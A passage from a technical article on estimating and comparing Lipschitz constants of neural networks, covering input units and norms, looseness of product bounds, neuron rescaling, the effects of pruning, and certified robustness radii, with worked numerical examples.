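However, a network too small to memorize the wrong labels can't change its output sharply to fit them. If the labels are completely random, the best it can do is ignore the input, which gives a constant of 0. Khromov and Singh therefore expected the constant to rise with the share of wrong labels and then fall once the network could no longer fit them. They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found this pattern in the sampled lower bound. More noise moved the peak towards wider networks. A difference between two models could therefore come from label quality,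 even if the architectures are the same.

### Units and norms

Changing the units of the input rescales every Jacobian without changing the network's behaviour. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance between images is 255 times as large, so the Lipschitz constant and its upper and lower bounds are all 255 times smaller.

Normalizing the colour channels changes the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 4.4 for the ImageNet classifiers of Khromov and Singh. This factor is easy to miss because some software normalizes the image inside the model and some does so before the model receives it.

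Image size has a similar effect. One could use a classifier for 32 by 32 pixel images on 224 by 224 pixel images by first replacing each block of 7 by 7 pixels with its average. The averaging step has a Lipschitz constant of 1/7, so the combined network's constant is at most a seventh of the original. The combined network may still respond to the same visible change in the same way, because that change now covers 49 times as many pixels and is therefore seven times as large in Euclidean length.

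The Lipschitz constant depends on the choice of output. A network that predicts house prices in dollars has a constant 1,000 times as large as one that predicts the same prices in thousands of dollars. Using a classifier's probabilities instead of its logits halves the product bound, but can reduce the sampled lower bound by many orders of magnitude if the network is very confident on every sampled image.

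The estimate also depends on the norm used to measure changes in the input. For $n$ input values, the Euclidean length of a change is between 1 and $\sqrt n$ times its infinity norm (the largest change in any value). If the output norm stays the same, the Lipschitz constant for the infinity norm is therefore between 1 and $\sqrt n$ times the Euclidean one. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values, $\sqrt n$ is about 388.

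The true factor within this range depends on the network. If a linear function with a single output depends on only one input value, its Euclidean constant and its constant for the infinity norm are equal. If it depends equally on all 150,528 values, with a slope of 0.001 for each, the constants are 0.388 and 150.5 respectively. Changing the norm can also reverse the ranking of two functions. A function with gradient $(1,0)$ has a larger Euclidean constant than one with gradient $(0.8,0.5)$ (1 versus 0.94) but a smaller constant for the infinity norm (1 versus 1.3).

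### How looseness multiplies over layers

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the looseness of the product bound to the fact that it holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The bound therefore ignores the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative. For the function $r(3x)-r(2x)$, the product bound is $\sqrt{13}\times\sqrt2\approx5.1$. If the activation slopes could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the function's slope could reach $3+2=5$. Restricting them to between 0 and 1 lowers this maximum to 3. The true constant is 1, because both ReLUs have slope 0 when $x<0$, and the function's slope is $3-2=1$ when $x>0$.

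Such overestimates multiply over many layers. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network. If that network computes $-r(x)$, the block computes $x-r(x)$, which is 0 for positive $x$ and $x$ for negative $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The usual bound is 1 plus the constant of the small network, which gives 2. Fifty of these blocks in a row compute the same function as one, so the true constant is still 1, but the product bound is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

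Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that the product bound is exact for a single layer under mild conditions, but can be arbitrarily loose once a second linear layer follows the activation function. In one of their examples, the network has a single input and an even number $d$ of hidden neurons, with input weights of 1 and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. For $d=100$, the product bound is 100 regardless of the biases, but the true constant depends on them. It is 0 if all the biases are equal, because the neurons cancel, and 50 if the biases alternate between 1 and −1, because half the neurons switch on before the others.

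They conclude that each layer can add an overestimate proportional to its width, which makes the bound exponentially loose in deep networks. Their examples prove that this can happen, but not that it happens in every trained network. They also cite published cases in which the product bound was too high by factors from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$.

Training can also tighten the product bound. The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(10,0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,10)$ multiply to the identity, so together they have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but their product bound is 100. Replacing both with the identity lowers the bound to 1 without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues argue that the weights of large networks can usually be changed in this way, so adding the product bound to the training loss should make it tighter. They prove this only for networks without nonlinear activation functions.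 If it also holds for practical networks, product bounds don't give a fair comparison between a model trained with this penalty and one trained without it.

### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU network can have a much larger product bound than another network that computes exactly the same function. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by 1,000 multiplies its output by 1,000. So if you multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network's output doesn't change. The Jacobians, and therefore the sampled lower bound, also stay the same.

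Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with both weight matrices equal to the identity. The product bound is 1. After rescaling the first neuron, the matrices are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1000&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.001&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm of $W_1$ is now 1,000, while the norm of $W_2$ is still 1 because the second neuron's outgoing weight hasn't changed. The product bound is therefore 1,000 times as large as before, and larger factors would increase it without limit. If the hidden layer had only one neuron, the two changes would cancel.

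Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip avoids this problem in networks with one hidden layer because it multiplies the two matrices, with the gates between them, before taking the norm. LipSDP avoids it in deeper networks too if each neuron has its own multiplier.

Ordinary training may not create such extreme imbalances. Kuang and colleagues trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and searched for the rescaling that minimized the product bound. The search took 31 seconds and reduced the bound from 26.78 to 21.94, a factor of 1.22, which is far less than an order of magnitude. ECLipsE, the layer-by-layer semidefinite method, took 4 minutes and 46 seconds and gave a bound of 17.88, so rescaling achieved about half of ECLipsE's reduction in this one network. Rescaling is still worth doing before comparing product bounds, because it is quick and leaves the function unchanged.

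*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2025) introduces a bound that doesn't change under rescaling. It bounds how much the output can change when the weights change and the input stays the same, so it can't replace the product bound, which bounds the effect of a change in the input.

Their bound uses every path through the network from an input to an output. For each path they multiply the weights along it. They also include paths that start at a neuron's bias. Let $\Phi(\theta)$ be the list of all these products for a network with weights and biases $\theta$. If no weight or bias changes sign between $\theta$ and $\theta'$, Gonon and colleagues prove that

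$$\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1\le\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\;\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect the products, because each path through it contains one weight multiplied by 1,000 and one divided by 1,000.

Setting the weight 0.5 to zero in the one-input network $0.5\,r(x)+3.5\,r(x-4)-3\,r(x-5)$ removes one path product of 0.5. At $x=10$, the theorem bounds the change in output by $10\times0.5=5$, and the output changes by exactly 5.

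The path products also give an upper bound on how much a change in the input can change the output. In the same network, they are 0.5, 3.5 and −3, leaving out the paths from the biases. The slope is the sum of the products whose gates are open, so its absolute value can't exceed 7, the sum of the absolute values of all three. This is slightly tighter than the product bound of 8.0 but still well above the true constant of 4. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 raises the product bound to about 4,610 but leaves the path bound at 7.

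### Splitting a millionfold gap

In a hypothetical example, developers report product bounds of 30 for image classifier A and 30 million for image classifier B. Both bounds are for the logits and use Euclidean length for inputs and outputs. The developers also report sampled lower bounds of 3 for A and 3,060 for B, computed on the same images.

Model A takes pixel values from 0 to 255, and model B takes values from 0 to 1. In B's units, A has a lower bound of 765 and a product bound of 7,650. The product bound is 10 times the lower bound for A, but about 9,800 times for B, which contributes a factor of 980 to the gap between their product bounds. The remaining factor of 4 is the ratio of B's lower bound to A's. Suppose B's logits are typically twice as large as A's on the same images. Dividing B's logits by 2 would leave its predictions unchanged and reduce the remaining factor to 2.

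| Source | Factor in the lower bounds | Factor in the product bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel range | 255 | 255 |
| Larger logits | 2 | 2 |
| Other differences in steepness | 2 | 2 |
| Looser product bound | 1 | 980 |
| Total | 1,020 | 999,600 |

This split is correct only if both lower bounds fall short of the true constants by the same factor, which the developers can't check from these numbers. In B's units, A's true constant lies between 765 and 7,650, and B's lies between 3,060 and 30 million. B could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to about 39,000 times as sensitive as A.

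## How pruning changes the estimate

Deleting a weight sounds as if it could only make a network less sensitive, but it can also do the opposite. Take the matrices

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the last entry of $A$ or of $C$ to zero gives $B$, whose spectral norm is 1.618. This deletion raises the norm of $A$ from 1.414 and lowers the norm of $C$ from 2. The $-1$ in $A$ cancels part of the output, so $A$ maps the input $(1,1)$ to $(2,0)$, while $B$ maps it to $(2,1)$. A matrix without negative entries has no cancellation, so deleting its weights can never raise its norm.

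Deleting a single weight $w$ changes the spectral norm by at most $|w|$, but many deletions together can have a large effect. A Hadamard matrix is a larger version of $A$, with entries of 1 and $-1$ and orthogonal rows. The standard 64 by 64 Hadamard matrix has a spectral norm of 8. Deleting every $-1$ removes 49% of the weights and raises the norm to 33. In a ten-layer network made of such matrices, the product bound rises by a factor of about 1.4 million. The true Lipschitz constant rises by at least as much, because all the remaining weights are positive and every layer stretches the same direction most. No real network looks like this, but the example shows that pruning alone can raise the constant by orders of magnitude.

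Structured pruning removes whole neurons, which deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices. Deleting them never raises a matrix's norm, so pruning without retraining can't raise the product bound. But it can raise the true constant. The function $r(3x)-r(2x)$ from the previous section has a constant of 1 and a product bound of 5.1. Removing the second neuron leaves $r(3x)$, whose constant and product bound are both 3.

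Pruning also affects how unevenly a matrix stretches different directions. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures this unevenness. It is 1 for $A$ and 2.6 for $B$. According to *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), heavily pruned weight matrices tend to have high condition numbers, which makes a network more vulnerable to noise even if pruning has lowered the upper bound on its local Lipschitz constant. One possible reason is that a badly conditioned layer can shrink the differences between classes while still stretching the noise.

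### Small changes over many layers

Pruning has a predictable effect on the spectral norm of a large random matrix. If the entries of an $n$ by $n$ matrix are independent with mean zero, its spectral norm is about $2\sqrt n$ times their root mean square. Deleting 90% of the weights at random leaves a tenth of the sum of squares, so the norm falls to $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ of its original value. If the weights are Gaussian and the 90% smallest in magnitude are deleted instead, the remaining tenth accounts for 44% of the sum of squares, so the norm falls only to 0.66 of its original value.

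The next table extends this to ten layers. It illustrates the product bound for random Gaussian layers that are pruned without retraining and are wide enough for each neuron to keep many weights.

| Sparsity | Random pruning, one layer | Random pruning, ten layers | Smallest weights first, one layer | Smallest weights first, ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1/32 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1/100,000 | 0.66 | 1/60 |
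| 99% | 0.10 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.29 | 1/230,000 |

At 90% sparsity, the bounds from the two ways of choosing which weights to prune differ by a factor of two for one layer and by a factor of more than 1,600 for ten. A statement such as "pruning to 90% lowers the bound" therefore means little without the pruning method and the depth.

Trained layers can behave differently, because training adds patterns that extend over many weights. Suppose most of a layer's stretching comes from one pattern spread evenly over the whole matrix. The weights in the pattern all contribute to the same direction, so deleting 90% of them at random leaves about 0.1 of the stretching instead of 0.32. Over ten layers, the product bound would then fall by a factor of about $10^{10}$.

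*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) uses the product of the weight matrices' norms, an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, to argue that sparser networks are more robust. A smaller local constant lets a network tolerate a larger distortion. But a decrease in the upper bound doesn't show that the constant itself has fallen. In the $r(3x)-r(2x)$ example, pruning lowers the product bound from 5.1 to 3 while the true constant triples.

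### What can undo the fall

Engineers rarely use a network straight after pruning. They may rescale the remaining weights, recompute the averages in the normalization layers, or continue training, and any of these steps can reverse the fall shown in the table.

Rescaling the remaining weights is the simplest case to analyse. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) studies fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, pruned before training. If $s$ is the sparsity and $L$ the number of layers, random pruning multiplies the spectral norm of the Jacobian by about $(1-s)^{L/2}$. The product bound changes by the same factor, but the Jacobian norm is the actual slope at an input. Multiplying the remaining weights by $(1-s)^{-1/2}$, which is 3.2 at 90% sparsity, restores the root mean square of each matrix's entries. The paper proves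 that the Jacobian norm then approaches that of the dense network as the layers get wider.

This held in experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer and MNIST inputs, but broke down at around 99% sparsity. At that sparsity, each neuron has an average of 2.6 incoming weights from the previous layer, and about one neuron in thirteen has none.

Magnitude pruning needs a different factor because it keeps the large weights. At 90% sparsity, the correct factor is about 1.5. Using 3.2 instead would make each layer about 2.1 times too steep, and ten layers about 1,600 times too steep. Dadoun and colleagues saw this kind of instability in their experiments. Their formula for magnitude pruning is an approximation for sparsities close to 100%. At 90% it gives 1.72, which makes the Jacobian 3.6 times too large over ten layers. At 50% it gives 1.53 instead of 1.04, which makes the Jacobian almost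 50 times too large over ten layers.

Their proofs don't cover trained weights or batch normalization, which rescales activations. Suppose pruning makes all of a layer's outputs 0.32 times as large. As long as the normalization layer uses the statistics stored from the dense model, the Jacobian shrinks by the same factor. Once the layer recomputes them, it divides by a standard deviation that is also 0.32 times as large, so the Jacobian returns to its original size.

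Recomputing the normalization statistics after pruning can make the pruned network steeper than the dense one. For example, suppose a neuron computes $0.5x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 5.1, so after normalization the gradient has length 0.22. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.5, even though that term accounts for most of the variation. With the old statistics, the gradient then has length 0.20. With recomputed statistics, the standard deviation is 1 and the gradient has length 1, which is 4.6 times its original length. If this happened in ten successive layers along the steepest direction, the Jacobian norm would grow by a factor of about four million. Recomputing the statistics may take only a single pass over some training images, so a paper can easily leave out this step.

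If pruning reduces the Lipschitz constant by a very large factor, retraining has to reverse most of that reduction, because a nearly flat classifier can't be both accurate and confident. Consider two images from different classes at a distance of 10. Suppose that, for each image, the network's logit for the correct class is 5 higher than its logit for the other class. The difference between the two logits then changes by 10 from one image to the other, so the logit vector must move by at least 7.1. The Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 0.71, whether the network is dense or pruned. If pruning had reduced the constant from 70 to 0.0007, retraining to the same confidence would raise it again by a factor of at least 1,000.

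There is also a theoretical reason why a retrained sparse network might end up steeper than the dense one. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, extend an earlier theorem, the law of robustness, to pruned networks. It applies to functions with a single output that fit $n$ noisy examples with $d$ input values each. If the average squared error is below the noise level by some amount $\epsilon$, then with high probability

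$$L\ \gtrsim\ \epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p_{\text{eff}}}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The effective number of parameters, $p_{\text{eff}}$, counts the remaining weights plus the information that the choice of weights carries about the training data. The idea is that fitting noise with few parameters requires a function that bends sharply.

If the weights to remove are chosen without using the data, pruning to 90% sparsity divides $p_{\text{eff}}$ by ten and raises this minimum by a factor of 3.2. If they are chosen using a fully trained network, the minimum may rise less. Kumar and colleagues tested this indirectly by measuring how many noisy examples pruned networks could memorize. At the same sparsity, networks that were repeatedly trained and pruned memorized more than networks pruned at initialization. They didn't measure any Lipschitz constants, and the theorem gives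 only a minimum, which the true constant could greatly exceed. At 50% sparsity, the minimum rises by a factor of at most about 1.4, so the theorem alone can't explain a difference of several orders of magnitude.

### How far pruning moves the output

A different question is how much the output changes at a fixed input when a pruned network replaces the dense one. This matters for controllers, networks that turn the state of a machine, such as a drone's position and speed, into a command. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, derives a bound for this case. Without biases, if pruning changes the matrix of layer $k$ by $\delta W_k$, the command for a state $s$ changes by at most

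$$\|\delta W_k\|_2\;\|s\|_2\prod_{\ell\ne k}\|W_\ell\|_2 .$$

The layers before $k$ determine the maximum length of the vector that reaches layer $k$, and the layers after $k$ determine how much they can magnify the error. Biases in earlier layers add similar terms because they can lengthen that vector.

For example, suppose a controller has two layers, each with the matrix $A$ from above and a ReLU. Deleting the $-1$ in the second layer gives $\|\delta W_2\|_2=1$, so the bound is 1.41 for a state of length 1. The largest actual change is 1, at $s=(1,0)$. The bound is usually much looser in deeper networks because it contains a product bound. With ten layers of norm 2, removing weights with a combined norm of 0.1 gives a bound of 51 for a state of length 1.

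When pruning affects several layers, Shamrai adds up their bounds, using only the norms of the dense matrices. This is wrong because deleting weights can raise a matrix's norm. Two layers that each use the 64 by 64 Hadamard matrix are a counterexample. If you delete every $-1$ from both, the formula allows a change of at most 512 for a state of length 1, but the output changes by about 1,016 for the state whose 64 entries all equal 1/8. Using the larger of the dense and pruned norms for each layer repairs the formula. The bound for a single pruned layer is correct.

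The paper has no experiments, and even a correct bound of this kind constrains sensitivity to the input only weakly. If the pruned controller's command always stays within 0.01 of the dense controller's, it could still jump by 0.02 between two neighbouring states, so its slope could be very large.

### Smoothness of the training loss

Some evidence that pruning raises "the Lipschitz constant" concerns the gradient of the training loss, not the network's output. In *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020) studied why sparse networks take longer to train. They measured how quickly this gradient changes as the weights change. When it changes quickly, training has to take small steps.

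They pruned two networks at initialization and then trained them. Every 100 iterations, they computed the loss gradient at the current weights and at ten points along the next training step. They divided each change in the gradient by the distance moved and kept the largest quotient. The averages over training were:

| Sparsity | Simple-CNN | ResNet-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 3.87 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 8.74 |
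| 70% | 0.81 | 9.54 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 11.18 |

At 90% sparsity, the value is about three times that of the dense network in both cases. This fits the observation that the sparse networks needed more steps to reach the same error. Lee and colleagues also conclude that the prediction function itself becomes less smooth, but they didn't measure its smoothness.

A network's sensitivity to its input and the smoothness of its loss can vary independently. In a network with one weight $w$, output $wx$ and loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, the output changes with the input at a rate of $|w|$. The loss gradient with respect to the weight is $x(wx-y)$, which changes with the weight at a rate of $x^2$. Increasing $w$ from 1 to 100 therefore makes the network 100 times as sensitive to its input but leaves the smoothness of the loss unchanged.

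### A published comparison that spans 16 orders of magnitude

*On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues, 2022) compares dense and pruned networks. In an appendix, it reports the "Lipschitz constant" of four ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and credits the measure to Scaman and Virmaux.

| Model | Sparsity | Reported value | Relative to dense |
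|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | $7.27\times10^{18}$ | 1 |
| Edge-popup | 50% | $2.92\times10^{11}$ | 1/25,000,000 |
| CroP | 50% | $6.62\times10^{27}$ | 910,000,000 |
| EarlyCroP | 50% | $8.95\times10^{20}$ | 123 |

Edge-popup learns which weights to delete but doesn't train the weights. CroP deletes weights before training, choosing them to preserve the flow of gradients through the network. EarlyCroP applies the same criterion early in training.

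Ayle and colleagues describe their metric as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They don't state the algorithm, the inputs, the norm, or whether the output was the logits. They cite Scaman and Virmaux, who computed both upper and lower bounds, so the citation doesn't confirm which kind they used.

These values are so large that they are probably product bounds, or something close to them. At a slope of $7\times10^{18}$, a rounding error of $10^{-8}$ in the steepest direction would change the logits by about $7\times10^{10}$ if the slope persisted over that distance. An upper bound can easily be this large because no input has to attain it. AutoLip gives an upper bound of $3.6\times10^7$ for AlexNet, which has eight layers of weights. That is a factor of 8.8 per layer, and 18 layers with this factor would give about $10^{17}$. Only the code or the weights could confirm that the values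 are product bounds.

If the values in the table are product bounds, modest differences per layer are enough to explain the gaps between them. If we treat ResNet18 as 18 layers in a row, CroP's value corresponds to layers 3.1 times as steep as the dense network's, and Edge-popup's to layers less steep by a factor of 2.6. This does not explain what caused the differences per layer.

Sparsity alone can't explain the differences between the estimates, since all three pruned models have the same sparsity and their values span 16 orders of magnitude. Deleting weights doesn't explain much by itself either. For 18 random Gaussian layers, removing half the weights would lower the product bound by a factor between 2 and about 500, depending on which ones. But the values for CroP and EarlyCroP are higher than the dense network's, and the value for Edge-popup is lower by a factor of 25 million.

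The low value for Edge-popup may reflect its untrained weights more than pruning. Edge-popup keeps its weights at their random initial values, while training usually increases both the weights and the product bound of the other models. A dense network with untrained weights would have been a useful comparison.

CroP and EarlyCroP use the same criterion and the same sparsity, yet their values differ by a factor of 7.4 million. The difference could come from the moment of pruning or from chance. Ayle and colleagues trained their models with three seeds (starting points for the random numbers) and reported average performance, but the table doesn't show the spread or whether its values are also averages. If they are, a single model could account for nearly all of a value. For example, if two seeds gave $10^{20}$ and the third gave $2\times10^{28}$, the mean would be $6.7\times10^{27}$, which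 is close to CroP's value.

Batch normalization could also inflate a product bound for a pruned network. If pruning deletes all the incoming weights of a channel (one of a convolutional layer's output feature maps), the channel's output is constant, with zero variance. The normalization layer then applies its largest possible factor, typically about 316. No change in the input can pass through this channel, so the true constant is unaffected. But a program that bounds the two layers separately multiplies this factor by the norm of the whole convolution, whose other channels are still active. Four such layers would raise the product bound by a factor of up to $10^{10}$, which is more than the gap between CroP and the dense model. Merging each normalization layer with the convolution before it and recomputing the bound would test this explanation.

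The table also omits the accuracies and the size of the logits, so more confident models may account for a further part of the gaps. It is weak evidence even on whether pruning raises or lowers the constant. Ayle and colleagues write that every pruning method except Edge-popup gave a higher constant than the dense model, but the table includes only two of those methods, and the paper tests eight methods in total.

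There seems to be no published table of sampled lower bounds for trained dense and pruned networks under one protocol. Dadoun and colleagues compare Jacobian norms directly, but for untrained networks and at randomly chosen inputs. Latorre and colleagues give a tight lower bound for a trained network at 95% sparsity, but no value for its dense version. Determining whether pruning typically raises or lowers the constant of a trained classifier, and by how much, would require Jacobian norms for the same images from several pairs of dense and pruned networks with known accuracies.

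### A protocol for a fair comparison

The experiment needs more than two models, because "dense" and "pruned" usually differ in several ways at once. For each seed, train one dense network and derive the others from it:

| Model | What to compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dense | | |
| 2. Pruned, with the old normalization averages | 1 | Deleting weights |
| 3. Pruned, with recomputed averages | 2 | Normalization |
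| 4. Pruned and retrained | 3 | Retraining |
| 5. Dense, trained for the same extra time | 4 | The whole effect of pruning, without the effect of longer training |
| 6. Randomly pruned and retrained | 4 | The choice of weights |

Model 6 should have the same sparsity as model 4 in every layer, not just overall. Otherwise the comparison confuses the effect of which weights are pruned with the effect of how many are pruned in each layer. Methods that prune before training need a separate comparison, in which the dense and pruned networks start from the same initial weights and train for equally long.

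Matching accuracy is harder. One option is to use the highest sparsity at which the retrained network's test accuracy stays within half a percentage point of the dense network's. Ending the dense network's training early to match a less accurate pruned network is a worse option, because the Jacobian norm grows during training. The randomly pruned network will often be less accurate, so the comparison is worth repeating at a lower sparsity where all three networks have similar accuracy. Equally accurate networks can still have logits of very different sizes, so it helps to report the typical gap between the two highest logits on the test images and to give each bound both as it is and divided by this gap.

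The comparison should use the same images, pixel units and number of rounds of power iteration for every model, with the logits as output. Each model should also be evaluated at the steepest inputs found for the others. For CIFAR-10, 20 rounds on all 50,000 training images take 2 million Jacobian products per model. Training for 50 epochs takes 2.5 million passes, so the measurement takes roughly as much computation as the training.

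Five seeds are a reasonable minimum. Since the values may differ by large factors, it makes sense to average the logarithm of each seed's pruned-to-dense ratio. If the base-10 logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of 2, the 95% confidence interval from five seeds extends by a factor of about 2.4 in each direction. An average ratio of 1.5 would then be indistinguishable from no effect, but a ratio of 100 would be clear. The table should also include the individual values, because an average can hide that pruning raised the bound for three seeds and lowered it for two.

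## What an estimate implies for local robustness

A classifier changes its prediction when another class's logit overtakes the predicted class's. How far an input can move before that happens depends on how fast the logits change and how far apart they start. The Lipschitz constant bounds only how fast they change. To estimate robustness near an input, you also need the margin, which is the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit.

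### The certified radius

Suppose the logits $f$ have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, and the network predicts class $c$ for the input $x$ with margin $m$. For class $j$ to win, the difference $f_c-f_j$ must fall by at least $m$. This difference is the dot product of the logit vector with a vector that has a 1 for class $c$, a $-1$ for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so moving the logits by a distance $d$ changes the difference by at most $\sqrt2\,d$. Since a change $\delta$ in the input moves the logits by at most $L\|\delta\|$, the prediction cannot change as long as

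$$\|\delta\|<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 2 and $L=5$, the certified radius is $2/(5\sqrt2)\approx0.28$. No shorter change can alter the prediction, however an attacker chooses it.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this relation in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to certify large networks, and the same relation is the main theorem of the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). Once $L$ is known, certifying another image takes a single forward pass. But as Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. If the network misclassifies a certified image, it makes the same mistake on all nearby images.

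Bounding the difference between two logits directly can give a larger radius. Take the logits $10x+2$ and $9x$ at $x=0$, where the margin is 2. The logit vector has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{181}\approx13.5$, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.105. But the difference between the logits is $x+2$, which has slope 1, so bounding it directly certifies a radius of 2, the exact distance to the decision boundary. The drawback is the number of pairs, which reaches 499,500 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) lists the computation needed for pairwise bounds during training as a limitation of its method.

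### Using only the slopes near the input

The formula above uses a constant for the whole domain, although only the slopes near $x$ matter. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a local version. For each other class $j$, let $m_j$ be the amount by which the logit of $c$ exceeds that of $j$ at $x$, and let $K_j(R)$ be the largest gradient norm of $f_c-f_j$ within distance $R$ of $x$. For Euclidean distance, the certified radius is the largest value, over all choices of $R$, of

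$$\min\left(R,\ \min_j \frac{m_j}{K_j(R)}\right).$$

Inside a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, the lead over class $j$ shrinks at a rate of at most $K_j(R)$, so it lasts for a distance of at least $m_j/K_j(R)$. Outside the ball the lead could shrink faster, so the certified radius cannot exceed $R$.

The one-input network from the first section shows why this limit is necessary. Let its output be the logit of class A, and let class B have a fixed logit of 8. At $x=2$, the logit of A is 1, so the network predicts B with a margin of 7. The global constant of 4 gives a certified radius of $7/4=1.75$. Within distance 2 of the input, the slope is only 0.5, which gives a radius of $7/0.5=14$ that the limit reduces to 2. Any larger ball includes the steep stretch and gives 1.75 again, so the best certified radius is 2. The prediction switches at $x=7$, a distance of 5 from the input, so certifying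 a radius of 14 without the limit would have been wrong.

The theorem assumes a differentiable network, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced CLEVER, extends it to ReLU networks.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global constant is the wrong measure even for an ideal classifier, which would be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes. The sharp transitions would determine its global constant, even though most inputs would be far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

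In *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2023) get local bounds by finding neurons that stay off throughout a neighbourhood and removing them from the weight matrices before computing the norms. In typical settings this reduced the bound by a factor of 2 to 3. Their certificate divides the margin by $2L$ instead of $\sqrt2L$, which is valid but makes every radius 29% smaller than necessary.

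### What a lower bound implies

A sampled lower bound cannot replace $L$ in the formula, because dividing by too small a number makes the radius too large. Suppose class B has a fixed logit of 4 in the one-input network, so the prediction switches at $x=4.5$. At $x=3.5$ the margin is 2.25. Sampling the slope at $x=1$, 2, 3, 7 and 9 gives a lower bound of 1 and so a radius of 2.25, but the prediction changes at a distance of 1. The true constant, 4, gives a valid radius of 0.56.

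The same mistake can occur in software meant to compute an upper bound. If power iteration stops 1% below the spectral norm in each of 50 layers, the product is 39% too small and every radius is 65% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration. They also describe an audit that found exploitable errors in the published code for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than such a certificate allows.

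A lower bound limits the radius that the formula can certify. If the true constant is at least $\ell$, so is every valid $L$, and the certified radius is at most $m/(\sqrt2\,\ell)$. Assuming that Scaman and Virmaux's bounds for their ten-layer digit classifier are for the logits, AutoLip's upper bound of 4.5 million certifies a radius of 0.0000016 for an image with a margin of 10. Simulated annealing gave a lower bound of 107.8, so even the exact constant over all inputs would certify at most 0.066. You can therefore work out how much a better upper bound could achieve before computing it.

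The limit on a local certificate is weaker than the limit on a global one. Suppose the logits' Jacobian has norm $\ell$ at a point at distance $d$ from the input. A ball that excludes this point has a radius below $d$, and a ball that includes it can certify a radius of at most $m/(\sqrt2\,\ell)$. The local certificate based on the logits' constant is therefore at most the larger of these two numbers. For a margin $m$ of 2 and a norm of 100 at distance 3, the global formula can certify a radius of at most 0.014, but a local certificate could be as large as 3.

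A large lower bound does not prove that an adversarial example exists near a given input. The steep point may be far from the input. Moving in the steep direction may raise the logit of the predicted class, or raise all logits equally. The steep stretch may also be too short to change the prediction. A slope of 1,000 over a distance of 0.0001 changes the output by only 0.1, which isn't enough to overcome a margin of 2 even if the stretch starts at the input.

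### What an adversarial example proves

Conversely, an adversarial example that is close to the original input, relative to the margin $m$, implies a large Lipschitz constant. Let $g$ be the logit of the originally predicted class $c$ minus the highest other logit, with $c$ kept fixed as the input moves. Then $g=m$ at the original input and $g\le 0$ at an adversarial example. If the two inputs are a distance $r$ apart, the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at least $m/r$, and that of the logits is at least $m/(\sqrt2\,r)$. If the domain contains the line segment between the two inputs, both bounds also hold locally, within distance $r$ of the original input.

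For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that the margin of a ResNet-56 fell from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. Near this image, the Lipschitz constant is therefore at least about 146 for the margin and 103 for the logits. They compared the ResNet with a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image. The second network's margin must have been about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but its prediction was stable over more than three times the distance.

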